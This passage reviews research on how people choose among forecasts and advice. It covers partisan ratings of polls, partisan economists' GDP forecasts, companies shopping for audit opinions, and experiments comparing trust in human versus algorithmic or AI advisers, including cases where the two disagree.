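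Marino Fages points out that he couldn't see whether participants looked anything up, or where. If paying them for accuracy made them search, they may have consulted sources they would normally avoid. He thinks the narrower gaps suggest they did, but people could also have moderated their answers without reading anything. Participants paid for accuracy took only about half a minute longer on average.

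### Rating polls by who is ahead

Voters who dislike one poll can usually find another. Kuru, Traugott and Pasek (2016), in *If my candidate is behind, the poll must be biased*, described how partisans and strategists in the 2016 US campaign openly attacked polls that showed their candidate behind and promoted those that showed a lead.

Madson and Hillygus (2019), in *All the Best Polls Agree with Me*, tested whether ordinary voters judge polls in the same way. In October 2016, they showed each participant in a national survey one poll with Hillary Clinton either one or nine points ahead of Trump. Participants rated how accurate, trustworthy and informative it was, and the researchers combined the answers into a 13-step scale. Among the roughly 1,070 people who supported either candidate, Clinton's supporters rated the nine-point poll about three steps higher than Trump's supporters did.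 The two groups rated the one-point poll about the same.

The other experiment, with 600 people online in April 2017, used a poll on whether immigrants from Muslim countries should have to register with the government. Some participants saw 61% in favour, some saw 61% against, and the rest saw an almost even split. Participants who agreed with the majority rated the poll two to three steps higher than those who disagreed. This experiment is the stronger of the two because it showed each side in the majority. The election experiment never showed Trump with a large lead, because the researchers thought nobody would have believed it at the time.

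Madson and Hillygus see motivated reasoning in these results, because people with the same opinion judged the same kind of poll differently depending on its outcome. But an unmotivated person could do that too, like the consumer in Gentzkow and Shapiro's model. A Trump supporter whose neighbours were all voting for Trump had some reason to doubt a nine-point Clinton lead, and Clinton won the national vote by only about two points. The analysis used the candidate each person supported, not the margin they expected, so the results don't show how much of the distrust those expectations justified.

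Each participant in these experiments saw only one poll, so the ratings show opinions of a source, not a choice between sources. Ozan Kuru, Josh Pasek and Michael Traugott came closer to measuring choice in *When polls disagree*. Before the 2016 election, they showed more than 900 Americans a screenshot of a news article about two polls. The polls had either the same candidate ahead or different ones, and each was of either high or low quality. Participants rated the polls' accuracy, said which one they thought reflected the public's support for the candidates, and predicted the result if an election were held the next day, according to the University of Michigan's *Voters agree with polls that favor their candidates* (2019).

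People again found polls more credible when their candidate was leading, but the bias shrank when the two polls visibly differed in quality. More educated participants became better at identifying the good poll. Less educated participants became less biased but weren't as good at telling which poll was better. This fits the laboratory evidence on desirability bias, where hope had the most influence when the evidence was evenly balanced. A news site that prints two polls side by side without describing their methods gives readers evidence that looks evenly balanced.

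### Economists with party affiliations

Economists with different political leanings give a source shopper rival forecasts to choose from. The *Wall Street Journal* regularly surveys professional economists and publishes their forecasts by name. In *Partisan Bias in Professional Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Kay, Ryngaert and colleagues (2023) used the names to look up political donations, voter registrations and jobs in presidential administrations. They could classify 55 of the 233 forecasters as Democrats and 56 as Republicans. The table shows the two groups' average forecasts, from 1986 to 2023, of annual growth in GDP (the country's total output) two quarters ahead.

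| | Democratic economists | Republican economists |
|---|---|---|
| Under Democratic presidents | 2.60% | 2.64% |
| Under Republican presidents | 2.68% | 3.11% |

The two groups agreed under Democratic presidents, but Republicans forecast over 0.4 percentage points more growth under Republican presidents. Kay, Lakdawala and Ryngaert (2025) put the gap at 0.3 to 0.4 points in a later version with the same title. They used a larger sample and identified the affiliations of 122 out of more than 300 economists (Lakdawala, 2025). Economists who donate to a party or register with one may be more partisan than those the researchers couldn't match, so the gap across the whole profession could be smaller.

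The partisan gap in growth forecasts may come from belief rather than hope. Kay and colleagues found that Republican economists became more optimistic when tax cuts were prominent in public debate. Lakdawala, quoted in Wake Forest University's *Are professional economists truly objective when forecasting GDP?* (2025), thinks these economists sincerely believe tax cuts do more for growth than Democratic economists think they do. Growth is hard to forecast from the available data, which leaves more room for such beliefs. The researchers found no partisan gap in forecasts of inflation, unemployment or interest rates, so the renter can't get a lower mortgage rate forecast by choosing an economist by party.

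Someone who wants to hear that the economy will boom under a Republican president loses a little accuracy by choosing a Republican economist. Under Republican presidents, the Republican group's average forecast missed actual growth by 3.16 points, and the Democratic group's missed by 2.96. Both groups were so far off that a slant of 0.4 points added only about 7% to the error. The models would predict this for sources whose errors overlap heavily.

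These records show that slanted forecasts are available, but not who uses them. The newspaper doesn't print the economists' affiliations, and nobody has recorded which economists its readers believe. A partisan reader could still pick an economist from her own party by choosing the growth figure she likes best.

### Companies that change auditors

In auditing, public records show both who chose a source and what it concluded. A listed company must hire an outside auditor to examine its accounts and publish an opinion on them. Most opinions are clean, but an auditor can qualify one by objecting to part of the accounts. It can also warn of serious doubt that the company will survive roughly the next year, which amounts to a forecast. Directors badly want clean opinions because lenders and investors read them. Directors also have a say in who the auditor is, since companies pay their auditors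 and can replace them.

Regulators and accountants call it opinion shopping when a company looks for an auditor who will give it the opinion it wants. This is mostly what Contessa calls cynical shopping, because the directors know the company's finances and want the opinion for other people to read. Unlike the renter, they are probably not fooling themselves.

A simple test for opinion shopping is whether companies get better audit opinions after changing auditors. In 1982, the accounting researchers Chee Chow and Steven Rice found that US companies changed auditors more often after a qualified opinion, but those that changed were no more likely to get a clean opinion the next year than those that stayed. This suggests that companies tried to shop for better opinions and failed.

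Clive Lennox showed in 2000 why that comparison can mislead. Companies that leave an auditor differ from those that stay, and some may stay because their current auditor is the lenient one. The relevant comparison is with the opinion the same company would have received had it made the opposite choice, which nobody can observe. Lennox estimated it from data on UK companies. He modelled how a company's chance of an unfavourable opinion depended on its finances, its previous opinion and whether it had changed auditors. He then used the model to calculate that chance for every company, once as if it had changed and once as if it had stayed, and tested whether the difference helped to predict whether the company actually changed auditors.

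Suppose, for example, that one group of companies has a 40% chance of an unfavourable opinion if they keep their auditor and 25% if they change. For a second, healthier group, the chance is 15% if they keep their auditor and 30% if they change. If every company shops successfully, the first group changes and the second doesn't. A researcher would then find unfavourable opinions at 25% of the companies that changed and 15% of those that didn't, and may conclude that changing auditors backfires. Yet every company made the choice that lowered its risk, and the opposite choices would have raised the rates to 40% for the first group and 30% for the second.

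Lennox found that companies tended to make the choice with the lower predicted chance of an unfavourable opinion. He concluded that UK companies successfully shopped for opinions, which contradicted most earlier research.

Other researchers have since applied his approach elsewhere. In 2016, Nathan Newton and colleagues reported that US companies shopped for clean opinions on their internal controls, the procedures meant to keep accounts accurate, and did so more where audit firms competed harder for clients. The same year, Feng Chen and colleagues used Chinese audit reports, which name the partners who sign them, and found that companies shopped among partners as well as among audit firms.

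How much of this is shopping is open to dispute. Lennox's estimates depend on how accurately his model predicts what auditors do, and auditors know things about their clients that never appear in a database. For example, a new chief executive might clean up the accounts and also bring in a new auditor. If the model doesn't account for the clean-up, the better opinion will look like a result of the change of auditor. Some switches also aren't the company's choice, because auditors sometimes resign from clients they consider too risky.

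Even if companies choose auditors for their opinions, those opinions aren't necessarily wrong. An overcautious auditor may warn about a sound company, and if the company switches auditors out of self-interest, it may end up with a more accurate one. To identify such cases, researchers need to know what happened to the companies afterward. They can check how many companies with clean opinions soon went bankrupt, though bankruptcies are rare and a company can survive by luck.

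Unlike the economists in a newspaper survey, auditors also have a financial reason to give the opinion a client wants, because the client can take its fees elsewhere. A company may therefore get a clean opinion just by hinting that it might leave. If it then stays, its shopping won't appear in the record of auditor changes.

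## Experiments that label advice as human or AI

Nearly all the forecasters, pollsters and auditors in those surveys and records were human. Whether an AI system makes source shopping easier depends partly on how readily people accept a forecast from a machine. A welcome 6.5% from a chatbot may tempt the renter more or less than the same number from an economist, depending on which she trusts more. Psychologists have tested this mostly by making people choose between a human forecaster and a formula, and by giving people the same advice under different labels.

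### Giving up on a better forecaster

Psychologists have known since the 1950s that simple statistical formulas usually predict better than human judges, and that judges tend not to use them. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) tested whether one reason is that people forgive a person's mistakes more easily than a machine's.

In their first experiment, 361 people acted as admissions officers for a business school. They used real data on past applicants, such as test scores and interview ratings, to predict how well each had done compared with classmates, on a scale from 0 to 100. A statistical model made predictions from the same data. Before the paid part, some participants made 15 practice forecasts and saw their own results, some saw the model's results, some saw both and some saw neither. Each then chose whether to be paid for the model's forecasts or their own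 on ten more applicants, earning a dollar for every forecast within five points of the truth.

In the paid round, the model's forecasts were off by about 22 points on average, compared with 27 for the participants' own, and betting on the model would have earned them $1.78 instead of $1.38. Yet people who had seen the model make forecasts were less likely to bet on it than people who hadn't, even when they had just seen it outperform them.

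The pattern held when 1,036 people online ranked US states by their number of airline passengers, even though the model's errors were only about half as large as theirs. It also held when the alternative to the model was another participant's forecasts instead of their own. Across the five studies, 83% of those who saw both sets of practice results saw the model do better.

People seem to have expected too much of the model. In the large airline experiment, participants who hadn't seen any forecasts thought the model would rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got 6. They expected to get 17 right themselves and got about 2. Seeing the model's mistakes lowered participants' confidence in it, but seeing their own mistakes didn't reliably lower their confidence in their own forecasts. It is sensible to lose some confidence in a forecaster that gets 6 states right instead of 30, but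 not to switch to one that gets about 2 right.

Outcome feedback steered people towards the more accurate adviser in Jaquiery and Yeung's Oxford experiments, but away from it in Dietvorst's. One difference is that the Oxford participants had no reason to expect near-perfection from either adviser. Another is that Dietvorst's participants mostly had to give up their own forecasts to use the model's, and when they were equally confident in both, most of them bet on the human.

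### The same number under two labels

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found something close to the opposite. They used the judge-advisor design and gave everyone the same advice. In the first experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph and then saw an estimate of 163 pounds, one pound below the true weight. Half read that it was the average guess of earlier participants, and half read that an algorithm had calculated it from such guesses. Other participants forecast songs' ranks in the next *Billboard* chart, or how attractive and funny a stranger would find a possible date. The table shows the average weight of advice.

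| Task | Advice credited to people | Advice credited to an algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Weight from a photograph | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Song rankings | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Romantic attraction | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Weight from a photograph, student sample | 0.35 | 0.50 |

Someone whose first guess was 183 pounds would move to 174 at a weight of 0.45, and to 177 at 0.30. The gaps in the table run from 12 to 16 points. In the pooled data from *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, a good description increased an adviser's influence by about the same amount. People may simply take the label "algorithm" to mean that the adviser is good.

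Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the romance experiment. The researchers expected participants to give the algorithm's advice 14 points less weight than advice from other people, but participants gave it about 12 points more.

Logg and colleagues found two situations in which the preference for algorithms shrank. The first was when the alternative was one's own estimate. They repeated the airline task with 403 people who had not seen any forecasts. When choosing between the algorithm and another participant, 88% bet on the algorithm, but only 66% bet on it over themselves. People overweight their own estimates whoever the adviser is, so researchers who ask participants to choose between an algorithm and themselves can mistake this for a dislike of algorithms.

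The second was when the judges forecast for a living. Logg and colleagues gave 301 people online and 70 US national security professionals the weight task and three forecasting questions from 2016. The questions asked how likely it was that Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 electric cars that year, that a Western government would impose sanctions over a cyberattack by the end of the year, and that Britain would formally start leaving the EU by the following July. The online participants gave more weight to advice when it was labeled as coming from an algorithm. The professionals gave little weight to any advice, and when it had the algorithm label, their final forecasts were less accurate than the online participants'.

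Three questions are too few to establish Logg and colleagues' conclusion that ignoring good advice made the professionals less accurate. The advice was 20% for Tesla, which fell short, 12% for sanctions, which came two days before the deadline, and 54% for Britain, which did start the process. Its Brier scores, where lower is better, were 0.04, 0.77 and 0.21, an average of 0.34. Answering 50% to all three questions would have scored 0.25, so the advice the professionals turned down wasn't clearly good on these questions. Had the sanctions come a few days later, the advice would have looked excellent, with an average of 0.09.

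### Before and after the mistakes

The two sets of experiments conflict less than their titles suggest. In the groups that hadn't seen the model's results, Dietvorst's participants also preferred the model or were about evenly split. Logg and colleagues never showed people how well the algorithm had performed. So people may trust an algorithm at first and stop when they see it make mistakes.

Harvey and De Baets (2024), in *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts*, tested how general this pattern is. Earlier experiments had found it when people forecast from a set of facts about each case, as with the business school applicants, but researchers had found the reverse when people extended a series of past values, such as monthly sales. Harvey and De Baets suspected that the results differed because the studies of individual cases asked people to choose between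 forecasts, while the studies of series measured how far people moved towards advice. When they asked people to choose between forecasts of a series, feedback had the same effect as in the studies of individual cases. The effect disappeared when they told people how accurate the two types of forecast were. One way to counter aversion to an algorithm is therefore to show a summary of its accuracy next to the human's, instead of showing individual errors.

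Experimenters can also keep the record identical and change only its stated source. Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025), in *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, showed 900 people 24 sequences of eight successes and failures, and told them the sequences came from an AI model, a human forecaster or rolls of dice. After each sequence, participants decided whether to count on the next outcome being a success. A better record (say, six successes out of eight instead of two) raised their willingness to do so most when they thought the sequence came from a human, less when they thought it came from AI, and least when they thought it came from dice.

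That does not fit well with the idea that people punish machines harder for mistakes. If they did, a poor record should have counted against the AI more than against the human, making the gap between good and bad records larger for AI. Herold and colleagues also told some participants that they had done well in the task and others that they had done badly, then let them choose between AI and human predictions for a final round. The effect of this feedback on their choice did not differ between people who had been relying on AI and people who had been relying on humans. However, participants judged sources only by strings of successes and failures, and never had to hand over a forecast of their own.

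The renter could realistically be in either position. She is like a participant in the experiments by Logg and colleagues if she has never checked a chatbot's mortgage forecasts, and closer to Dietvorst's participants if she remembers one that was badly wrong last year. A person who dislikes a chatbot's new forecast will also find it easy to remember its old mistakes, but none of these experiments tested whether people remember those mistakes more when the forecast is unwelcome.

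### Saying which source one prefers, and using it

The experiments so far measure either which source people choose or how much weight they give to advice, so they don't test the natural expectation that people are more persuaded by the source they prefer. In *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice*, Himmelstein and Budescu (2023) ran two studies in which people forecast geopolitical events, received advice and could revise their forecasts. They also asked people which source they preferred. People favoured human advice on politics and algorithmic advice on economics. In the second study, they preferred a combination of the two to either alone, whatever the subject.

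These preferences did not affect how persuasive the advice was. People decided whether to revise mainly by comparing the advice with their own view, including how far it was from their first forecast and how confident the adviser was relative to them.

This matters more for source shopping than the dispute over aversion and appreciation, because source shopping works through the comparison between a forecast and the person's own view. The renter may sincerely say she trusts economists and not chatbots. If she behaves like these participants, a chatbot forecast she likes will still sway her, because once she sees a number she responds to it and not to its author. Surveys of trust in AI are therefore a poor guide to what people will do with an AI forecast.

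The finding still doesn't show that people shop for sources. Advice can be far from someone's first estimate without being unwelcome, and that distance can either increase or decrease its influence. Someone who put the chance of an event at 30% has almost nothing to revise when the advice is 33% and good reason to reconsider when it is 70%, but she may also reasonably suspect that such distant advice is mistaken. Few participants are likely to have cared much how the events turned out, and nobody had to choose between forecasts.

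*The impact of hybrid human–algorithm advice and cost on advice solicitation* (2025) reports two geopolitical forecasting experiments in which people chose an adviser, then saw its forecast and decided whether to revise their own. They tended to choose combined human and algorithmic advice when it was available. But how they revised didn't depend on which source they had chosen, and having the combination available didn't make them more accurate.

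When advice cost money, people asked for it more selectively and gained more accuracy when they did ask. A renter can get another chatbot forecast for almost nothing, so she has no such reason to be selective. The participants also couldn't source shop because they picked their adviser before they saw a number, whereas a renter with a chatbot and Fannie Mae's website open side by side can see both forecasts before picking one.

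*Using Advice Without Considering Its Quality* (Bregolin, Hopfensitz and Panova, 2026) tested in the laboratory whether a source can win customers by telling them what they expect to hear, as Gentzkow and Shapiro's reasoning implies. Advice in line with what participants already had reason to expect didn't raise demand for the adviser and hardly changed their opinion of its quality, which counts against the simple view that people reward agreement. The advice influenced their guesses whatever they thought of its quality. If that holds generally, people may follow a forecast without deciding that its source is good.

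### Paying for a stock forecast

Earlier research on financial advice had mixed results. In a 2009 experiment, people forecasting stock prices relied less on an algorithm than on a human, while in a 2023 experiment, clients were most willing to hand their investment decisions to an algorithm. Hanaki, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Overvaluing Algorithmic Advice*, measured the preference in monetary terms.

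Their participants in Japan saw a year of an unnamed stock's prices and forecast its price 30 days later. A perfect forecast earned 20 points, and each percentage point of error cost one. After ten forecasts, participants stated the most they would pay per question for advice, up to 10 points, then forecast the same ten stocks again. For each question, the computer drew a random price, and anyone whose maximum was at least that high paid the price and saw the advice. Nobody could therefore gain by overstating or understating what the advice was worth to them. A person with a maximum of 4 points would buy advice on about 40% of the questions and pay about 2 points each time on average. She would lose points by buying it unless it reduced her error by an average of at least 2 percentage points.

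Some participants could buy forecasts from a machine-learning algorithm, others the average forecast of certified financial analysts, and others the average forecast of students like themselves. Participants offered the most for the algorithm's forecasts and the least for the students'. Those who bought the algorithm's forecasts relied on them as heavily as those who bought the analysts' forecasts relied on theirs, although the algorithm's were the least accurate of the three. Participants paid more for advice than it earned them, and overpaid most for the algorithm's.

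Hanaki and colleagues suspected that participants overpaid because the algorithm's description was impressive, or because they had too little feedback to learn from. In a second experiment, detailed descriptions didn't significantly raise what people would pay. Participants could also change their offers repeatedly, with detailed feedback on how good the advice was and whether it had earned back its price, but they still overpaid. They raised their offers when the advice had improved their forecasts, without giving much thought to whether the improvement covered the price.

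Dietvorst's participants abandoned a good algorithm after seeing its mistakes, while these participants kept paying for a poor one. They could combine its advice with their own forecasts, so buying it didn't mean giving up their own judgement. Stock prices are also so hard to predict a month ahead that people may not blame the algorithm for a large error.

A researcher could easily mistake this kind of overvaluation for source shopping. If the renter takes the chatbot's 6.5% because she believes anything calculated by a machine must be sophisticated, she has misjudged the chatbot's reliability, but she hasn't chosen the forecast for its content, since she would have accepted 7.5% just as readily.

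### Analysts who use AI

Banks increasingly offer forecasts that people and AI systems produce together. In August 2024, researchers showed 1,800 American investors a forecast that the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, would return 5% over the next year. The wording came from a real outlook by the investment bank Goldman Sachs. One group read that the bank's analysts had made the forecast, another that the analysts had used advanced AI tools to make it, and a third that an advanced AI model had made it alone.

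Before seeing the forecast, the investors expected an average return of 8.3%. They typically closed about half of the gap between their own expectation and the forecast, so someone who expected 8.3% would have moved to about 6.6%. They moved significantly less when the analysts had used AI. They found the analysts' forecast the most credible and the AI model's the least.

In a follow-up with 600 people, attributing the forecast to ChatGPT instead of an unspecified AI model didn't restore trust. In another, 600 investors read the forecast first and learned its source only after revising their own estimates. They then found the AI forecast less credible, though its wording hadn't changed. Women, Democrats and people who knew more about AI moved further towards forecasts involving AI than others did.

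The analysts were from Goldman Sachs and the AI model was unnamed, so part of the gap may be due to the bank's reputation. The 5% forecast was also lower than the typical investor expected, which is bad news for people who own shares. Some investors may have distrusted AI in general, while others may have used the AI label as an excuse to dismiss a disappointing forecast. The researchers didn't test a higher forecast, such as 12%, which could have helped separate these explanations.

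In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025), a large European savings bank sent customers investment advice either from AI alone or from AI with a banker who had the final say. The banker's involvement didn't make the advice worse. According to Hanaki and colleagues, customers were more likely to follow the advice that involved a banker, particularly for risky investments. So in finance, adding AI to an analyst seems to make a forecast less persuasive, while adding a banker to an AI seems to make it more persuasive. People forecasting world events, however, preferred the combination to a human alone.

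### Someone to blame

People sometimes favour a source for reasons unrelated to accuracy or the forecast itself. In *Managerial advice-taking*, Aschauer, Sohn and Hirsch asked 143 managers from German-speaking countries to forecast next year's sales of walking frames for an imaginary business. Each manager received a forecast from a marketing expert or an AI system and could adjust it. The researchers deliberately made the forecast bad by using a method that lags behind a rising trend.

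A manager who missed by more than 10% had to write an explanation to the board. But in half of the groups, managers who left the adviser's forecast unchanged didn't have to explain anything, however wrong it was. The table shows how far managers adjusted the bad forecast on average, and how much they missed by in the end.

| | Average adjustment | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Human expert, no protection from blame | 5.1% | 17.0% |
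| Human expert, protection from blame | 2.8% | 18.4% |
| AI, no protection from blame | 5.2% | 17.0% |
| AI, protection from blame | 6.0% | 17.0% |

Managers adjusted the human's bad forecast less when they could blame the human for it, but they didn't do the same with the AI's. Aschauer and colleagues think managers doubted that a superior would accept blaming an AI system. Managers who felt comfortable interacting with the AI adjusted its forecast less than those who didn't, possibly because they found it more plausible to blame the AI.

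The evidence is thin. The difference between human and AI advisers in the effect of protection from blame was on the edge of statistical significance, and the evidence that error rose with the human expert was weaker still. The researchers also excluded 82 of the original 225 managers for failing comprehension questions, which left only 23 in the group with a human expert and protection from blame. Contessa's cynical shopper wants an expert whose opinion serves a purpose, and a manager who fears blame similarly wants an expert who can be blamed instead. This isn't source shopping, because the manager would accept any number as long as someone else has to answer for it. If managers do find AI harder to blame, AI forecasts would be less useful for this purpose than human ones.

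### Pooling the studies

Several teams have pooled hundreds of comparisons between humans and AI and report the results as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. At a d of 0.2, which is small, a randomly chosen person from the higher group outscores one from the lower group about 56% of the time if scores follow a normal curve.

*Not all AI is created equal* (2025) combined 440 effects from about 76,000 people over two decades and found an average d of −0.21, a mild aversion to AI. Only 67 of the effects came from measures of behaviour. Srinivasa Raja, Orazi and colleagues (2026), in *A meta-analysis of the effects of AI agent implementation on customer-level outcomes*, pooled 468 effects from nearly 83,000 people and also found that customers respond less favourably to AI on average. Both cover consumers' reactions to AI in general, so they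 are only a rough guide to how people react to AI forecasts. *Not all AI is created equal* describes the resistance as rapidly evolving, so older experiments may not reflect how wary people are of AI at the end of 2026.

Averages like these mix situations in which people react in opposite ways. MIT's *How we really judge AI* reports on a meta-analysis of 163 studies that tried to separate them. The researchers proposed that people favour AI when they think it is more capable than humans and see no need for advice tailored to the individual, and favour humans otherwise. The pooled d was 0.27 in favour of AI when both conditions held and 0.50 in favour of humans otherwise. A forecast of the national mortgage rate needs no tailoring, unlike advice on whether the renter should buy a house, so her reaction to the forecast should depend on whether she thinks chatbots forecast better than economists.

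The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises another meta-analysis, which separated people who have to act on advice from bystanders who only evaluate it. People deciding whether to follow a recommendation generally preferred human advice, while bystanders rated human and AI content about equally. The preference for human advice weakened when the decision felt remote, for instance because it had little personal relevance. These results suggest that the renter will lean towards the economists when she sets her budget, but might find the chatbot just as convincing when she reads about rates out of curiosity.

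But people who have to act don't always prefer human advice. Participants in the experiments by Logg and colleagues could earn money for accurate answers and still followed the algorithm more, and participants in the experiments by Hanaki and colleagues paid extra for an algorithm's advice. Guessing a weight or forecasting a stock price for a few yen may count as remote.

*Interaction Context is Key* (2025) pooled 89 effects from 32 experiments on ways to reduce algorithm aversion and found an average effect of 0.23, about the size of the aversion in the consumer studies. Irlenbusch's *Human Trust in AI* (2026) reviewed economic experiments from 2020 to 2026 and concluded that neither aversion nor appreciation describes people well, since they may neglect AI that would help them and rely too heavily on poor AI.

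### What the label effect averages over

The label on a forecast has a modest effect on average, and its direction depends on the setting. In numerical tasks, people often give an algorithm's advice 10 to 15 points more weight than another person's if they haven't seen either source fail. When investors and consumers make personal decisions, they more often lean slightly towards human advice.

The average result of a label experiment can't show whether people switch sources to get the forecast they want, because every participant sees the same number.

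A label experiment can miss differences between groups of people, as the invented weights below show. All three groups give human advice an average weight of 0.35 and AI advice an average weight of 0.45, so the experiment would find the same 10-point appreciation of AI in each.

| | Human, welcome forecast | Human, unwelcome forecast | AI, welcome forecast | AI, unwelcome forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
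| Nobody favours welcome forecasts | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| People favour them from both sources | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| People favour them only from AI | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.20 |

The last row would raise the most concern that AI makes source shopping worse. If the renter belonged to that group and first guessed 7.0%, a chatbot forecast of 6.5% would move her guess to 6.65%, while one of 7.5% would move it only to 7.1%. If the same forecasts came from an economist, both would move her guess by the same amount.

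The 15-point gap in the first photograph experiment could mean either that everyone moved a little further towards the algorithm or that 15 people in 100 who would have ignored a human adopted the algorithm's figure outright. Helmer and colleagues found that people seldom adopt advice outright but differ widely in how they use it, so the gap probably reflects some of both. Only the people who switch completely are source shopping.

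*Learning to choose between advisors, algorithmic and human, over repeated interactions* points out that most of this evidence also comes from one-off decisions. In many of the tasks, participants had no reason to hope for a particular answer. The investors who read the 5% forecast did have money at stake and an expectation that the forecast could contradict. If the researchers had also shown some of them a 12% forecast under the same three labels, they could have filled in a table like this one with real numbers.

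## Experiments in which human and AI sources disagree

A renter who sees both the economists' 7.5% forecast and the chatbot's 6.5% has to decide between them, unlike participants in a label experiment. Several teams have put people in roughly this position, though most participants had no particular reason to hope that one source was right.

### What a direct test would need

To test directly whether AI makes source shopping worse, researchers would use the swap described earlier with an equally reliable human and AI system, and would assign the outcome each participant hopes for. A search found no such experiment.

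The test would also need a second group who choose between two human forecasters. People already shop among economists, so evidence that they shop between an economist and a chatbot wouldn't show that the chatbot increased shopping. Suppose the share of people choosing the chatbot falls from 60% to 30% when its forecast turns unwelcome, as in the earlier example of hopeful house buyers, while in the second group an economist's share falls from 60% to 40%. The chatbot would then account for 10 points of the 30-point drop.

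An experiment would need about 80 people to detect the 30-point fall by the usual standards (an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the 5% significance level). It would need about 2,900 people to detect the 10-point difference between the two falls, because that difference is small and each of the four groups adds chance variation. No experiment in this section is that large.

### A radiologist and an AI system read the same scan

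The closest to a direct test comes from medicine. Madanay, O'Donohue and Zikmund-Fisher (2025), in *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*, asked 1,606 American adults to imagine having a scan for lung cancer. An alarming reading described a 9-millimetre nodule with a 5–15% risk of cancer and recommended another scan immediately. A reassuring one described a 7-millimetre nodule with a 1–2% risk and recommended another scan in six months. Some participants, chosen at random, got the alarming reading from the AI system and the reassuring one from the radiologist, while others got the reverse. Two more groups got only the reassuring reading, one group from a radiologist alone and the other from both sources. Everyone then chose between an immediate scan and waiting.

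| What the sources recommended | Chose the immediate scan | Chose to wait |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone: wait | 37.0% | 63.0% |
| Radiologist and AI: wait | 36.7% | 63.3% |
| Radiologist: wait; AI: scan now | 52.1% | 47.9% |
| Radiologist: scan now; AI: wait | 64.5% | 35.5% |

When the radiologist and the AI system disagreed, participants followed the radiologist 64.5% of the time if the radiologist recommended the scan and 47.9% of the time if the AI system did. Averaged over the two groups, 56% sided with the radiologist and 58% sided with whichever source recommended the scan. The content of the advice therefore mattered at least as much as its source.

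If participants had been shopping for good news, they should have favored the reassuring reading, but they favored the one that recommended a scan. This is weak evidence against shopping, because choosing a scan doesn't show which reading a person believes. Someone who thinks the reassuring reading is probably right may still want the scan, since a missed cancer is much worse than an unnecessary scan. More than a third of participants wanted the immediate scan even when nobody had recommended it, so the recommendation to scan may have been the one many of them wanted to hear. Participants were also only imagining the nodule.

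Madanay and colleagues measured something close to a preference. They asked participants whether, in medical matters, they tend to do everything possible or only what is necessary. They called the 40% who leaned most towards doing everything maximisers, and the 19% who leaned most towards doing only what is necessary minimisers. When the radiologist recommended more testing than the AI system, maximisers agreed with the radiologist 0.82 points more than people in the middle did, on a six-point scale. When the radiologist recommended less, maximisers agreed 0.47 points less. When the radiologist was the only source, or the AI system concurred, this preference made no significant difference to agreement, even if the advice was to wait.

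Source shopping would produce this pattern, but the questions about medical preferences came after the scenario, so people who had just sided with the scan may have described themselves as people who take action. Also, liking tests isn't the same as hoping for a particular result. If both recommendations are medically reasonable, a patient can fairly choose the one that suits her attitude to risk.

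Minimisers agreed less than people in the middle with a radiologist who recommended more testing than the AI system did, but they didn't agree significantly more with one who recommended less, so their responses weren't the reverse of maximisers'. Madanay and colleagues suggest that minimisers may have thought the AI system more accurate, or that the mention of cancer may have frightened them into setting aside their usual attitude.

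Participants also rated the radiologist lower when the radiologist was less worried than the AI system, at 6.8 out of 10 compared with about 7.5 in the other groups. The researchers fear that radiologists will learn to agree with alarming AI findings, or order needless tests, to keep their patients' confidence. The adviser in Liu and Sinchaisri's model exaggerates to pull the client away from the AI's answer. This pressure would instead push the human's advice towards the AI's answer, but in both cases the client no longer gets an independent second opinion.

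### Buy from one, sell from the other

Pal, Chua and Banerjee (2025), in *When algorithms and human experts contradict, whom do users follow?*, similarly reversed the advice given to investors. They showed 804 people two recommendations about a stock side by side, one from an algorithm and one from a group of analysts. Half saw the algorithm recommend buying and the analysts recommend selling, and the other half saw the opposite. Participants then rated how much they intended to follow each source, from 1 to 7.

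Participants' intention to follow the algorithm averaged 3.98, against 3.73 for the analysts. People who approved of algorithms were much more inclined to follow the algorithm than people who didn't (4.71 against 2.98), and approval of human experts was similarly related to intentions to follow the analysts. Participants reported these attitudes just after their intentions, so they may have made their answers match.

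People's intentions to follow the AI and the human were positively correlated (0.37), even though following both would have meant buying and selling the same stock. People more willing to take risks scored higher on both. The ratings therefore seem to measure, in part, how ready someone is to take investment advice at all, and they are a poor substitute for making people choose between the sources.

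Pal and colleagues analysed the answers by participants' attitudes rather than by which source recommended buying. Comparing the two halves of the sample would show whether an algorithm gains more followers than analysts do when it is the one recommending buying. The comparison still wouldn't show source shopping, because the scenario gave participants no reason to hope that the price would rise.

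### Learning which adviser to follow

Patients and investors in those experiments faced a disagreement only once, but someone who consults the same economist and chatbot for years can see how each performs. *Learning to choose between advisors, algorithmic and human, over repeated interactions* reports five preregistered studies of this situation, meaning the researchers recorded their plans before collecting data. The 1,351 participants earned money based on their choices.

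The studies used a well-known weakness in how people learn from experience. In an invented example, option A always gives 3 points, while option B gives 4 points 90% of the time and loses 16 points the other 10%. B beats A in 90% of rounds but averages only 2 points. People who learn by trying both tend to prefer B, and about a third of those who try it ten times never see the loss.

In the last four of five studies, participants repeatedly chose between gambles whose odds they didn't know, while a human adviser and an algorithm disagreed. The researchers had collected the human advice in the first study from people who had experience with such gambles. It tended to favour whichever option was better most of the time, even when that option was worse on average. Some algorithms recommended the option with the higher average payoff, and others recommended the one that was better most of the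 time.

Participants consistently learned to prefer whichever adviser amplified their bias, human or algorithm. This often overturned their initial preference for one kind of source. The strength of this effect depended on how easily they could tell which adviser was better most of the time.

A person's initial trust in humans or machines may not last long once she has used both. A chatbot could win over someone who distrusts AI by giving advice she likes, and a human economist could win over an AI enthusiast the same way. But the participants weren't quite source shopping, because they had evidence about their advisers, and the one they came to prefer had been right more often. They gave too little weight to the rare rounds in which it was badly wrong.

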